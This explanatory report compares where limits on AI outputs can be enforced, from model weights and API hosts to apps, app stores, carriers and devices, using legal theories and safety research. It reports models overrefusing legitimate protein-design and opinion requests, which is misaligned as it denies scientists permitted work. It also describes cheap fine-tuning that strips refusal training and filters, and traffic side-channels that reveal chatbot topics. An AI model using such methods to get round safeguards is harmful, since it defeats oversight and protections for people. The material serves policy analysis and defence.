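# Where to enforce limits on AI outputs: model weights, APIs, apps, app stores, carriers or devices

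## What are the layers between an AI model and its user?

Generative AI models produce text, images, audio and video, and people sometimes ask them for harmful or illegal material, such as fake sexual images of real people. Governments and companies have responded with rules about what these models may produce. Someone has to enforce those rules, and there are usually several companies between a model and its user that could.

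Six layers matter most. The model weights are the numbers, learned in training, that determine how a model behaves. The API (application programming interface) is the channel through which apps and users send requests to a model running on a provider's computers. The app is the program or website the user uses directly. An app store distributes apps, a carrier connects the user to the internet by mobile or fixed line, and the device is the user's phone or computer. An enforcement point is a layer where somebody applies a rule, together with whoever controls that layer. Lawyers and engineers have long argued over which enforcement point to prefer, and much of the argument is about what the controller of each one can see and do.

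### One request, step by step

Suppose a user wants to alter a photograph of a colleague with an editing app that sends requests to a commercial image model. An innocent request, such as a new background for the staff page, takes the same route as a request for a fake nude.

The app store acts before the user makes a request. Apple or Google decides whether the app may appear in its store, and can delist it later. Neither company sees the colleague's photograph or the words typed beside it, so they have to judge the app by its features, its advertising and any complaints. That gives them little evidence about an image editor. Mai, Heine and colleagues (2026) point out in *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* that the operations used to undress a photograph are individually harmless and common in legitimate tools. Delisting also removes the whole app, including its use for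 staff pages. In a well-known case that concerned speech rather than AI, Apple and Google removed Parler, a social network that had set itself apart by moderating less. Jonathan Zittrain, a Harvard law professor, recounts the case in Techdirt's *The Inexorable Push For Infrastructure Moderation* (2021).

The photograph and the instruction are readable on the phone before encryption, and the result is readable there after decryption, so software on the device can access all three. Barnes, Cooper and colleagues (2016) judged filtering at the ends of a connection the least likely to damage unrelated services in *Technical Considerations for Internet Service Blocking and Filtering*, an Internet Architecture Board document. But they noted that it needs the cooperation of the person holding the device. The owner chooses what to install, but the maker of the operating system decides what the phone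 permits, and a parent or employer may manage the device. On company computers, monitoring software can log which program contacted an AI service, as *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) describes. Apple once proposed checking users' photographs on the phone against known images of child sexual abuse, but suspended the plan after an outcry, according to Zittrain's Techdirt essay.

The app's developer sees the photograph, the written request and the account that sent them. *Build with child safety in mind*, OpenAI's guide for companies that build products on its models, lists ways to use this information. The developer can tie every upload to a user and compare images with digital fingerprints of known abuse material. It can also run classifiers (programs that sort requests or outputs into allowed and disallowed), send cases to human reviewers, limit the rate of requests and permanently ban accounts.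 Fingerprints match only images that someone has already catalogued. The colleague's photograph is new and harmless in itself, so here the developer depends on classifiers and reviewers.

Carriers know a good deal about their customers but can see very little of what they request. The FTC, the US consumer-protection agency, examined six major internet providers and found that many can verify who their subscribers are. But encryption hides text and images, leaving the carrier with network addresses and the size and timing of data packets, as Barnes and colleagues explain. The site's name has normally been sent unencrypted, so the carrier could see that as well. *TLS Encrypted Client Hello* (Rescorla, Oku and colleagues, 2026) sets out a standard for encrypting the name, though Rescorla and colleagues acknowledge that the server's address or an unencrypted lookup of the name can still reveal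 it.

The size and timing of encrypted traffic can reveal what a user is asking a chatbot about. *Whisper Leak* (2025) used a language model to generate 100 variants of a question about the legality of money laundering, mixed them with more than 11,000 unrelated questions, and trained a classifier to pick out the money-laundering ones from encrypted traffic alone. *Detecting Shadow AI* reports that the method worked across 28 models and cites work by Weiss and colleagues that inferred the topic of 53% of a chatbot's responses. Both results concern text that is streamed in pieces, and they give no reason to think that a carrier could tell whether an image edit produced a fake nude or a new background.

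So the carrier can act only crudely, by blocking an address or disconnecting the customer. The address may not belong to the company running the model. If the app relays requests through its own server, the carrier sees only a connection to the app's developer.

The content is readable again at the API. The host, the company that runs the model, receives the words and the photograph. It knows which developer sent them but may not know which user did. OpenAI recommends, but does not require, that developers attach a scrambled identifier for each end user.

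OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes the checks on an image edit in order. A language model first compares the request with the company's policy. A separate monitoring model then examines the text and the uploaded image, because a harmless photograph and a harmless-looking sentence can combine to produce an abusive edit. If the edit goes ahead, the monitor checks the finished image before the user sees it.

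OpenAI can refuse a single request, delay an answer while it runs further checks, or block a user's identifier, which it cannot currently undo. If a developer's traffic keeps crossing the risk threshold, OpenAI can cut off the developer's whole organisation, which also cuts off customers who did nothing wrong. The company currently lists suspicious activity in biology or chemistry as the grounds for blocking identifiers, but does not list abusive photo edits.

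A host can learn more from a series of requests than from a single one, but how much it learns depends partly on what data it keeps. Anthropic requires business customers who use its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models to let it keep their data for 30 days, while OpenAI has been testing a system meant to detect patterns of misuse without retaining data, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). OpenAI's existing zero-retention terms make customers responsible for their users' conduct, but OpenAI still keeps images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material so that staff can review and report them.

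The request finally reaches the model, which runs without anyone watching. The developer set any limits in the weights beforehand, by selecting the training data and training the model to refuse. OpenAI, for instance, uses classifiers to reduce the explicit material in its training data. The model receives only the words and pixels of the request, with no information about the account or its earlier refusals unless somebody adds it. The picture then returns by the same route. The host, the app's developer and software on the device can all inspect it, so they get a second chance to enforce limits, but the carrier does not.

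### The same request on a downloaded model

Now suppose the user runs an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, run and alter, on a home computer. The photograph never leaves the computer, so no API host reads the request and the carrier has nothing to block, though it may have delivered the weights months earlier.

| Layer | Who controls it | What they can see | What they can do | If the user runs a downloaded model |
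|---|---|---|---|---|
| Device | Owner, operating-system maker, sometimes a parent or employer | Photograph, words, result | Warn, filter, refuse to run software | Remains, largely in the user's hands |
| App | App developer | Photograph, words, result, account | Refuse, filter, review, suspend | Becomes local software, which need not report to anyone |
| App store | Store operator | The app, not the requests | Reject, delist | Often absent |
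| Carrier | Internet provider | Subscriber, addresses, size and timing of traffic | Block an address, disconnect | Carries only the download |
| API | Model host | Photograph, words, result, developer's account | Delay, refuse, filter, suspend a user or a developer | Absent |
| Model weights | Model developer | Nothing at the time of the request | Train the model in advance to refuse | The user can alter them |

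In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) distinguishes the developer who trains a model, the deployer who serves it to others, the user, and the fine-tuner who trains it further. On a home computer, one person can be the deployer, user and fine-tuner. According to Ansari, fine-tuning removes the controls inside a model, while controls on an outside platform can persist. A model run at home has no outside platform, so Ansari treats local use as a gap in coverage.

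The original developer can ask for contact details and agreement to a use policy before the download, and model-hosting sites count downloads. But as Mai and colleagues observe, such steps record who obtained a model and cannot constrain what that person does with it. Some developers also build in a watermark, a faint signal in each image that may link it to the model that made it. Research is divided on whether watermarks survive fine-tuning, and even if they do, they only help investigators after the harm has occurred.

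### Why the layers are not a ladder

Requests don't all pass through the same six layers, and one company often owns several of them. OpenAI trains models, hosts the API and runs the ChatGPT app. Google does the same with its own models and also operates an app store and the Android operating system. Ownership affects what a company knows about a user. A person who edits a photograph in ChatGPT does so under an account that OpenAI can suspend. If the same person uses the same model through another developer's app, OpenAI receives a scrambled identifier or no identifier.

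Users can also skip some layers. Many apps have a website that does the same job, and a visitor who opens it in a browser bypasses the app store. This matters a great deal for nudify apps, which turn ordinary photographs of real people into fake nude or sexual images. Mai and colleagues cite a finding that websites offering this receive over 40 million unique visitors a month.

Open-weight models don't always run on the user's own device. Anybody can put a downloaded model on a rented server and charge for access. Mai and colleagues call this a service, run by a third party, as opposed to a tool that users run themselves. The host of a service can see and refuse every request, although a host who makes money from fake nudes has little reason to refuse. Companies outside the six layers can sometimes intervene. Amazon suspended its hosting of Parler after the attack on the US Capitol in January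 2021, as Zittrain recounts in his Techdirt essay.

### Errors, reach and evasion

Overblocking means stopping lawful or harmless use along with the target, as when a filter stops someone from brightening a holiday picture because the people in it are wearing swimsuits. Underblocking means failing to stop the target. In an audit that Mai and colleagues cite, Daffalla, Chao and Zeng asked 155 face-swap services to put faces into nude images, and 70% did so.

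Coverage is the share of all harmful use that passes through a given layer. If 60 of every 100 abusive edits go through commercial APIs and the other 40 happen on home computers, the APIs have 60% coverage. Filters that catch 95% of the abuse reaching the APIs would then stop 57 of every 100 abusive edits.

People also respond to controls by circumventing them or moving elsewhere. Circumvention means getting around a control that is still in place, as when a banned user returns to the same app the next day. Displacement means that blocked users move to another service or layer, as when an app stops making nude edits and some of its customers switch to a downloaded model. Circumvention lowers the proportion of harmful outputs that a filter catches, while displacement lowers coverage. Displacement is harder to notice because the blocking company's own figures may improve while the harm continues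 elsewhere.

### How an accurate filter can be wrong most of the time

Overblocking depends heavily on the base rate, the share of requests that are harmful. In a hypothetical example, 100 of 1,000,000 requests are harmful, and a filter catches 95% of those but wrongly blocks 0.05% of the rest. It blocks 95 harmful requests and about 500 harmless ones, so only about 16% of its blocks are correct.

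In general:

share of blocks that are correct = (b × c) / (b × c + (1 − b) × w)

Here b is the base rate (0.0001 in the example), c is the share of harmful requests that the filter catches (0.95), and w is the share of harmless requests that it wrongly blocks (0.0005).

Catching every harmful request would barely help, because only 100 of the 600 blocks, or 17%, would be correct. Halving the wrong blocks would raise that share to about 28%. Moving the filter to a place where abuse is more common would help far more. If one request in 100 were harmful, about 95% of the same filter's blocks would be correct. A classifier that performs poorly on a general-purpose API might therefore do well inside an app that attracts abusers.

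Published tests seldom include all the numbers the formula needs. OpenAI ran prompts designed to produce forbidden images through its full set of safeguards. With the stronger of the two models tested, 1.09% of the prompts produced a forbidden image that the user would have seen. OpenAI warns that the figures do not reflect how often such prompts occur in real traffic. Because every prompt was an attempt to break the rules, the test measures underblocking and gives no value for w.

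At scale, w matters a great deal. People make more than 3 billion images a week with OpenAI's tools, according to the company's count in *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Images 2.5 with faster generation and precise editing* (2026). If each image were one request and the invented rates above held, the filter would wrongly block about 1.5 million requests a week. That may be tolerable if a block only means a refused edit. If the host suspended an account at every block, and each request came from a different person, it would suspend about five innocent users for each guilty one.

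## How should one choose where to enforce a rule?

A filter makes fewer wrong blocks where abuse is common, but that does not determine who should run it. Legal scholars debated who should police corporate fraud, and later who should police misconduct on the internet, long before the question arose for AI.

### The layers principle

In *The Layers Principle*, Solum and Chung (2004) argued that the law should regulate an internet problem at the layer where it arises. Their technical layers, from top to bottom, are content, applications such as the Web, transport (which breaks data into packets), the Internet Protocol (which directs the packets), the link to the physical network, and the wires and satellites.

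Regulators, on this view, should not make one layer treat data differently on the basis of information available only at another. If they must cross layers, they should cross as few as possible. Solum and Chung number the layers from 1 (content) to 6 (physical) and measure the crossing:

distance = |number of the layer with the problem − number of the layer regulated|

Making a website delete a forbidden page has a distance of 0. Blocking the site's IP address because of that page has a distance of 3, and cutting the country's cable has a distance of 5.

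Solum and Chung meant this as a strong presumption, which a regulator could override for a compelling interest such as saving lives. The regulator would first have to consider alternatives that respect the layers, and could not reject them merely because they cost more or worked less well.

Their fit thesis explains why a rule at a distant layer would both overblock and underblock:

1. The internet's lower layers carry whatever the upper layers hand them, without examining it.
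2. A lower layer therefore carries a great deal of innocent traffic alongside any harmful content.
3. The upper layers do not pass down the information needed to tell the two apart.
4. A rule imposed on a lower layer must therefore rely on a crude substitute, such as an address, which catches innocent traffic and misses some harmful traffic.

Solum and Chung imagine a country that cuts its connection to the rest of the internet to keep out pornography. Its citizens lose access to baseball scores and scholarly papers, and anyone determined to find pornography can still use a satellite link or an international phone line.

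Cutting the cable in this example stops everything on it. The pornography still gets through because people find another route, which has little to do with missing information and can also defeat a well-informed control. The argument about overblocking is stronger, but it depends on how mixed the traffic is. Blocking an address that serves only a nudify site would harm few innocent users.

The transparency thesis is a separate claim about the cost of innovation. A layer is transparent if it passes along data from the layer above without examining it or treating it differently based on its content. Transparency made it much cheaper for Tim Berners-Lee to develop the World Wide Web. A rule that makes a lower layer discriminate reduces transparency, and later inventors have to design around the rule. Programmers can cope with one such rule, but innovation becomes more expensive as rules accumulate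 and interact. Regulators cannot estimate the loss in advance because nobody knows which inventions the rules will prevent, so Solum and Chung prefer a general presumption to weighing each rule on its merits.

A rule can satisfy one thesis but violate the other. Solum and Chung describe a hypothetical registry of applications, where every data packet would carry a number identifying the program that sent it. Carriers could then block file-sharing programs much more accurately, but the network would no longer be transparent.

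### Objections from engineering

In *Layers*, a 2003 post on the blog of Princeton's technology-policy centre, CITP, the computer scientist Edward Felten responded to a draft. He agreed that plans which ignore layering are usually unwise, but called the layering principle a rule of thumb and a poor substitute for knowing how the network works. His counterexample was network address translation, which lets several devices share one internet address. It violates layering but is widespread and helpful, so banning it would satisfy the principle but disrupt the internet people use.

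Felten also thought that Solum and Chung had assumed part of their conclusion. They argue that layering implies the end-to-end principle, which puts most of a network's intelligence in users' machines rather than its core. Felten replied that engineers could have built deep layering into the core as well. The argument works only because Solum and Chung describe a network already designed around that principle.

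In *Protocol Layering and Internet Policy* (2013), law professor Christopher Yoo made a broader case against writing network layers into law. He explained that layers hide information from one another, which makes a network easier to build but less efficient to run. A law protecting today's layers would lock in that trade-off. Useful security tools, including spam filters that scan email inside the network, already violate layering. These filters often need to compare messages addressed to many people, which a single recipient's computer cannot do. Yoo also objected to judging a practice by whether it respects layering without considering whether it serves other aims, such as competition.

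Solum and Chung had anticipated some of this, and rejected an absolute rule partly because better architectures might be developed. Yoo's examples weaken the transparency thesis more than the fit thesis. They show that inspection in the middle of a network can be worthwhile, but it works there because the inspecting machine has the information it needs.

### Do AI's layers behave like the internet's?

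The layers between a model and its user are mostly companies rather than protocols, and the distance between them would predict little about what each one knows. The phone at the far end can read a request that the carrier in the middle cannot. What each company knows also depends on contracts, since a host could require developers to identify their users. The fit thesis therefore applies well to carriers and app stores, which know little about individual requests, but hardly at all to hosts and apps, which can read them.

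The transparency thesis is harder to apply to AI, because commercial AI services never promised to process every request without inspecting it. The closest equivalent to a transparent network is an open-weight model, which developers can build on without asking permission. A law that required the original developer to control every copy would end that freedom, and nobody could predict which products it would prevent.

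It is also hard to say where an AI problem arises. A fake nude depends on a user's intention, a model's ability and often an app's advertising, so "regulate the problem where it arises" could mean regulating any of three layers. A more useful rule for AI is to enforce limits where somebody has the information to do it well.

### Who makes a good gatekeeper?

A company that has the information may still have no wish to act on it. The legal scholar Reinier Kraakman studied this problem among professionals such as lawyers and accountants, whose clients sometimes commit fraud. Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, asked when the law should impose liability on people who did not commit misconduct but might have prevented it. Zittrain (2006), in *A History of Online Gatekeeping*, quotes his four tests and applies them to the internet. A duty makes sense when:

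- the misconduct is serious and practicable penalties cannot deter it;
- private incentives to prevent it are missing or inadequate;
- the gatekeeper can and will prevent it reliably, whatever the wrongdoer wants and whatever alternatives the market offers;
- the law can induce the gatekeeper to detect it at reasonable cost.

Kraakman also counted the cost to innocent third parties.

Fake nudes show how the tests work. Many of the people who make them are hard to identify, so the threat of prosecution may deter few of them. A well-known AI company has a reputation to protect, but the owner of a nudify app earns money from the abuse, so the law would have to give the owner a reason to prevent it. Reliability is the hardest test for AI to meet, because even if a host refuses every abusive edit, the user can still use a downloaded model.

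Kraakman distinguished three roles. A whistleblower tells the authorities about suspected misconduct. A bouncer refuses to deal with people who look bad by some simple standard. A chaperone has a continuing relationship with a client and can monitor and influence the client's conduct in detail.

| Layer | Closest role | Where the fit is poor |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Bouncer | The model knows nothing about the person asking, and anyone with a downloaded copy can alter it |
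| API | Chaperone to developers, sometimes whistleblower | The host may not know who the end user is |
| App | Chaperone to users | Some developers are the wrongdoers |
| App store | Bouncer to apps | The store sees no individual requests |
| Carrier | Bouncer | The carrier can block an address but cannot tell why a customer is visiting it |
| Device | Chaperone, or whistleblower if it reports its owner | The owner may be able to switch the control off |

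App stores can exert some close supervision over content by requiring developers to do it. Goodman (2024), in *A Principled Approach to Infrastructure Moderation*, points out that Apple requires apps carrying users' content to filter it, accept complaints and block abusive users. Apple leaves this work to developers and threatens to remove the apps of those who neglect it.

Zittrain expected pressure to shift to software developers as file-sharing programs stopped depending on central services that a court could shut down. He thought developers might have to write programs that they could recall or modify after users had obtained them. The developer of an open-weight model faces similar pressure but cannot recall the copies.

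A badly designed duty can also discourage monitoring. Zittrain recounts two American defamation cases from the 1990s. In the first, the court treated the online service CompuServe leniently, believing, wrongly, that it could not screen what users uploaded. In the second, the court held its rival Prodigy to the stricter standard of a publisher because it screened its message boards, and acknowledged that the company might now choose to be more passive. Congress later overrode the Prodigy ruling, but AI hosts would also be tempted to monitor less if running a filter made them liable for whatever it missed.

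### Who can prevent the harm most cheaply?

Economists would choose by cost, assigning liability to the "least cost avoider", which the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, defines as the party that can prevent or reduce the harm most cheaply. This reasoning draws heavily on Guido Calabresi's work on tort law, the law of compensation for harm. According to Schäfer and Schönenberger (1998), Calabresi held that tort law should do justice and minimise the combined cost of accidents, prevention, insurance and administration.

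The control that is cheapest to install may be a poor choice. Suppose 1,000 harmful outputs a year each do $10,000 of damage, for a total of $10 million. A filter at the API costs $2 million, stops 570 of them and blocks lawful use worth $500,000. With the remaining $4.3 million of harm, the total cost is $6.8 million. A carrier's block costs only $200,000, but it stops just 300 harmful outputs and blocks lawful use worth $3 million. With the remaining $7 million of harm, the total is $10.2 million, which is worse than doing nothing. These figures are invented, and in practice the value of lost lawful use is very hard to estimate.

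People who accept the theory still disagree about which party it identifies. The Cato Institute argues that when a securities firm uses a general-purpose model, the firm can prevent violations of securities law more cheaply than the model's developer, partly because it can employ a compliance team. *Principles For Product Liability (With Application To AI)*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, reaches the opposite conclusion for widely used products, because some users will always misuse them and only a safer design can prevent the harm. These positions are compatible, since a few regulated firms can supervise themselves in a way that millions of anonymous users will not.

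*The Cheapest Cost Avoider is Dead* (Segal, 2026) argues that AI often separates the person closest to the harm from the one able to control it. A doctor using a medical AI system may look like the cheapest cost avoider but has no control over how the developer trained it. Segal would place liability on whoever can best observe and govern the risk across all users, usually someone upstream. The argument is strongest for the kinds of cases Segal studies, such as medical AI and self-driving vehicles, where the person on the spot generally wants to avoid harm, whereas someone who requests a fake nude has chosen the harm.

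The theory matters in practice in the United States. Ramakrishnan observes in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that few rules constrain the developers of general-purpose models in advance, which leaves tort law to govern much of the risk of physical injury. But unlike a ban, liability allows a company to pay for the harm and carry on.

### Should infrastructure companies stay out?

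More than 50 civil-society groups, including the American Civil Liberties Union and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, have signed Protect the Stack, a statement against content policing by infrastructure companies such as carriers, web hosts, payment processors and domain name registrars. These companies can often only cut off a whole site or account. Many have no direct relationship with the people affected, who may never learn which company intervened or how to appeal. Switching to a competitor can be costly, and people in much of the world have only one carrier available.

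The signatories also warn that governments will seize on any power to intervene. Cloudflare, which protects websites from attacks that flood them with traffic, reported that after it withdrew its services from extremist sites, requests from authoritarian regimes to drop human-rights groups increased dramatically. This is the company's own account, and it covers requests rather than compliance, but it shows how quickly others notice a precedent. *Internet Infrastructure and Content Moderation in the Shadows* (Laketić, 2025) makes a similar case about domain names and welcomes a 2024 decision by ICANN, the body that oversees them, that its bylaws do not let it enforce contract terms regulating content.

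Goodman acknowledges these dangers but thinks they justify regulating infrastructure companies' interventions, not prohibiting them. Under Goodman's approach, the company closest to the content should act first. An infrastructure company that learns of harm should notify that company and, if it does nothing, take the mildest step that might work, such as a warning or a temporary suspension. It should act only on content that is clearly dangerous without much context, such as a credible incitement to violence. It should also consider its market power, since removal by Apple or Google does more damage than removal by one of many domain registrars. Goodman would also have infrastructure companies publish their rules, report on their decisions and follow fair procedures.

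This addresses the complaint about blunt tools better than it does the warning about governments. Published procedures may expose political pressure, but they cannot stop a government that controls the carrier. Protect the Stack allows "rare exceptions", and much of the dispute is therefore about how rare they should be.

For AI, the argument applies most clearly to carriers and to companies that rent out servers. An API host is different because it can refuse one request and answer the next, unless it chooses to cut off a whole developer.

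### A rule against bomb-making instructions

Suppose a law forbids AI services from explaining how to make a bomb, and a user asks for instructions through a homework app built on a commercial model.

Under the layers principle, the duty would fall on the host or the app, because both can act on the text itself. Carriers would not normally be involved. But saving lives is a compelling interest, so after considering measures closer to the content, a regulator could order carriers to block a service that openly supplied such instructions.

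Under Kraakman's tests, the host has a weaker case for refusing. The misconduct is serious, and someone prepared to die may not fear prison, but the host cannot reliably prevent it if the user can switch to a downloaded model. The host might do more good as a whistleblower, since a report to the police can still help after the user has switched.

A least-cost analysis can assign enforcement to a party whose controls are imperfect. One host's filter can cover millions of users, and preventing even a few bombings would justify a large expense, so the host should run the filter even if some users get around it. The answer might change for an app sold only to demolition firms, because the app's developer could check customers' licences more cheaply than the host could guess their purposes.

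Many supporters of infrastructure neutrality would oppose the carrier's block even in this case. Goodman might accept it as a last resort, although it is debatable whether bomb-making instructions can be identified with little context. Complete instructions are easy to recognise, but a chemistry lesson or a thriller may contain fragments of them.

The theories differ most over open-weight models. If the problem arises in the weights, the layers principle favours a duty on the model's developer. Kraakman's reliability test counts against that duty, because users can alter what they download. A least-cost analysis would depend on how much lawful use the public would lose if the developer withheld the model.

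### Six criteria

Each theory captures something the others neglect. Together they suggest six criteria for comparing layers:

- Coverage matters because a gatekeeper cannot stop what never reaches it, which is largely what Kraakman's concern with market alternatives comes to.
- Precision is the share of blocks that are correct.
- Resistance to circumvention is how hard the control is to get round.
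- Reversibility is how quickly and completely someone can undo a mistake. A user can retry a refused edit within seconds, but nobody can recall a released model.
- Accountability means that the people affected can find out who blocked them and why, and can appeal, and that outsiders can check the enforcer's record. Without it, as Van Loo warns in *The New Gatekeepers*, private enforcement can create "an expansive area of unaccountable authority".
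- Risk of abuse is the ease with which a government or company could turn the control against other targets.

These criteria often conflict. A filter that a phone's owner could not remove would be hard to circumvent, but a government could also use it to censor the phone. The right balance depends on the harm and on what happens after a block. For bomb-making instructions, a regulator might tolerate many wrong refusals, because each does the user little harm and a single miss could kill people. Reporting every wrongly refused user to the police would be much harder to justify.

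## Can limits built into model weights hold?

The weights are the only layer that every request to a model passes through, whether the model runs on a company's servers or on a home computer. But a limit in the weights is only useful if people can't easily remove it and it doesn't interfere with harmless requests.

### Refusing and not knowing

A language model acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining, when it learns to predict the next piece of text across a large collection of documents. Developers then adjust its behaviour in a shorter stage called post-training. They can build a limit into the weights at either stage.

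In refusal training, which is part of post-training, the developer gives the model examples of dangerous requests and trains it to decline them. This changes how the model responds but leaves most of its knowledge intact. Jain and colleagues (2023), quoted in *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), wrote that further training typically adds only a thin "wrapper" around a model's existing abilities. Anyone who has the weights can remove refusal training, usually at little cost.

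In data filtering, the developer deletes dangerous material from the training documents before pretraining, so the model never learns it. Reversing this takes more work than undoing refusal training, because someone has to find the missing material and teach it to the model.

Some developers use both data filtering and safety training. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a model whose makers removed sexual content and sensitive personal details from the training data, then gave the model safety post-training. They plan to add filters for individual harms later. In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues noted that several leading developers mentioned filtering, but none said precisely what they had removed or how they had checked the results. The best public evidence therefore comes from models that researchers trained to study filtering.

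### The *Deep Ignorance* experiment

O'Brien and colleagues wanted to know whether a filtered model would stay ignorant if somebody tried hard to teach it. They targeted biology that could help someone build a weapon, and filtered it out in three steps:

1. A language model drew up a blocklist of key terms from 24,453 sensitive biology documents.
2. A program searched the training data for these terms and kept every document with fewer than two of them, which was over 90% of the total.
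3. A classifier, which had learned partly from experts' labels, judged the remaining documents and deleted those it rated as dangerous.

A stricter version skipped the classifier and deleted everything the blocklist flagged, about 8% of the pretraining documents. The classifier added less than 1% to the computing needed for training.

The researchers trained several models from scratch on about 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). Each model had 6.9 billion parameters (individual weights), which is small by commercial standards.

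The researchers measured dangerous knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test on subjects such as virology. The test measures this knowledge indirectly, through harmless facts that tend to accompany it. Always picking the longest answer scores 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. The researchers therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. They also ran a version in which the model rated each answer without seeing the others. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version.

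Filtering did not noticeably lower scores on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading comprehension. But the researchers left virology out of the general-knowledge scores because it overlapped with the test of dangerous knowledge, so the results don't show how much help a virologist would lose.

Next, they retrained the models on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed. This took up to 10,000 steps, each a small update to the weights. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much retraining as models with post-training safeguards. They also still lacked the filtered knowledge after retraining on ordinary encyclopedia text. Retraining on that same text quickly disabled circuit breaking, a post-training safeguard that scrambles a model's processing of dangerous material. Companies often retrain models for harmless purposes, so they could remove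 a safeguard this fragile by accident.

Filtering a model's training data gives no protection when the user supplies the missing text. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when given the relevant abstract. Adding circuit breaking made the models worse at using the text, but no combination of safeguards held when the researchers both retrained a model and supplied the abstract. They point out that anyone who can find such a text with a search tool could read it without a model's help. But a model that can explain the text would still help a user who can't understand it.

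### The price of reversing a filter

Ten times as much retraining is still not much. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) calculated that one retraining run like those in *Deep Ignorance* would cost about $50 in computing, and that reversing the filter would cost less than $100. Their estimate assumes that the person already has suitable documents and the skill to train a model, which may be harder to get than the money.

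Maiwald and colleagues also ran their own experiment on protein language models, which learn from amino acid sequences instead of sentences. Biologists use these models to predict how a mutation will affect a protein. Developers typically release them with open weights, although the models could also help someone design a dangerous virus. The researchers trained models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins in the training data.

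As the models grew, the filtered ones improved only 36% as much as unfiltered models at predicting mutations in viral proteins, but 99% as much on other proteins. In the largest model, however, the researchers could be confident that predictions for viral proteins had got worse in only one family, the retroviruses.

Retraining on the missing proteins restored almost all the lost performance. This cost between $47 and $79 for the largest model, which had 3 billion parameters. The cost rose with model size, so the limits might be more expensive to remove from bigger models, but the experiment didn't include any.

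*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) argues that deleting documents does not determine how easily a model will learn the subject later, so missing information may not fully explain the resistance in *Deep Ignorance*. *DETER* (2026) tests a more active approach, using the dangerous documents during pretraining to make the subject harder to learn afterwards.

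### Deciding what to leave out

A filter for training data has to find dangerous material among hundreds of millions of documents. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) cites one that caught 98% of the material it targeted, but only 44% of what it flagged was dangerous, and the developer lost over 8% of its training data.

Removing individual tokens instead of whole documents wastes less training data, because a mostly harmless document may contain a few dangerous passages. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) develops this method. According to *DETER*, it preserves more useful knowledge for the same reduction in dangerous knowledge, and its effect grows with model size. Developers can also steer dangerous knowledge into particular parameters during training, then delete those parameters before release. *Beyond Data Filtering* reports that this can work even when the developer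 has identified only half of the harmful examples.

Filtering training data has a poor record against sexual images. The developers of Wan, an open-weight video model, said they had removed all inappropriate material from its training data. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (Cui, Wu and Zhang, 2026) draws on more than 8,000 videos from a board on 4chan, an anonymous forum, where users request fake sexual images of real people. Wan produced about two-thirds of the sexual videos in the study. Filtering probably works best when the removed material is hard to replace. Explicit material is much easier to find than expert writing on pathogens, and users can retrain Wan on it.

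### Refusing harmless requests

Refusal training can also make models refuse legitimate requests. Researchers measure this overrefusal with prompts that sound dangerous but are safe. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, Jordan (2026) sent thousands of such prompts to six models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and counted the models' own refusals separately from blocks by the providers' classifiers. The models answered almost every prompt in the classic sets, which had become too easy.

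Models still often failed to answer less familiar questions fully. In August 2026, Jordan also asked nine models for opinions, such as which institution of a given kind best fitted a particular criticism. Asked directly, they gave a full answer between 3.7% and 58.8% of the time, depending on the model. Some caution is reasonable, since an unfair answer could damage a reputation. The rates don't show how often models refuse ordinary users, because Jordan kept only questions that one of the models, Claude Opus 5, had refused at least once in a trial run.

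Scientists have particular reason to worry about inconsistent refusals. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on 141 protein-design prompts. Each set of three prompts applied the same task to a harmless human protein, a protein from a riskier organism, and one from a tightly controlled pathogen or toxin. Refusal rates ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%.

Grok 4.20 was the best at telling risky prompts from harmless ones, although six models refused more often. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 65% lower on this measure than earlier versions and was no better at catching risky prompts.

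Weidener and colleagues attribute nearly all of Anthropic's refusals to the company's API rather than to the model weights, because they carried the same standard reason code. The scientist is refused either way, and the effect is worse when the model is handling one step of a longer job. Weidener and colleagues cite a test by Cai and colleagues in which three of six leading models refused every protein-design task, which halted the whole process.

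### The same weights for everyone

Better training could prevent many of these mistakes, but it can't settle cases where the right answer depends on who is asking. A vaccine researcher and a would-be attacker can type the same question, and the weights are identical for both. Either can claim to work in a laboratory, and the model alone can't verify the claim. A company that hosts a model can verify its customers and pass the result to the model. On a home computer, users control all of the model's input, so they could fake that result. The developer of an open-weight model therefore has to choose one level of caution for everybody. Developers can also use training for purposes other than safety, such as making a model avoid political subjects.

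Filtering also withholds knowledge from legitimate users such as vaccine researchers. For hosted models, O'Brien and colleagues suggest keeping the dangerous knowledge in a separate database that only trusted users can reach. A filtered model can still use text that someone gives it, which is a weakness on a home computer but would let trusted users draw on the database. Steering the knowledge into removable parameters could achieve something similar, since, as Maiwald and colleagues note, it gives the developer one model for trusted users and another for the public. Both arrangements need a host to decide whom to trust, and the full model must never leak.

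### Why nobody can recall a released model

A company that discovers a fault in a hosted model can change or withdraw it, but the developer of an open-weight model can't do the same to downloaded copies, because people can run and copy the files without contacting the developer. The International AI Safety Report, which O'Brien and colleagues quote, says there is "no way to implement a wholesale rollback of all existing copies". The developer can publish a safer version, but nobody has to install it. A safeguard in open weights must therefore withstand attacks invented after release as well as those already known.

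This is a strong argument for testing a model thoroughly before release, and perhaps for not releasing it. Gomes (2026) warns in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that restrictions could drive users to informal channels and less closely supervised providers. Restrictions would also hurt countries that lack the computing power to train their own models. Gomes would rather pair open release with safeguards in the computing hardware.

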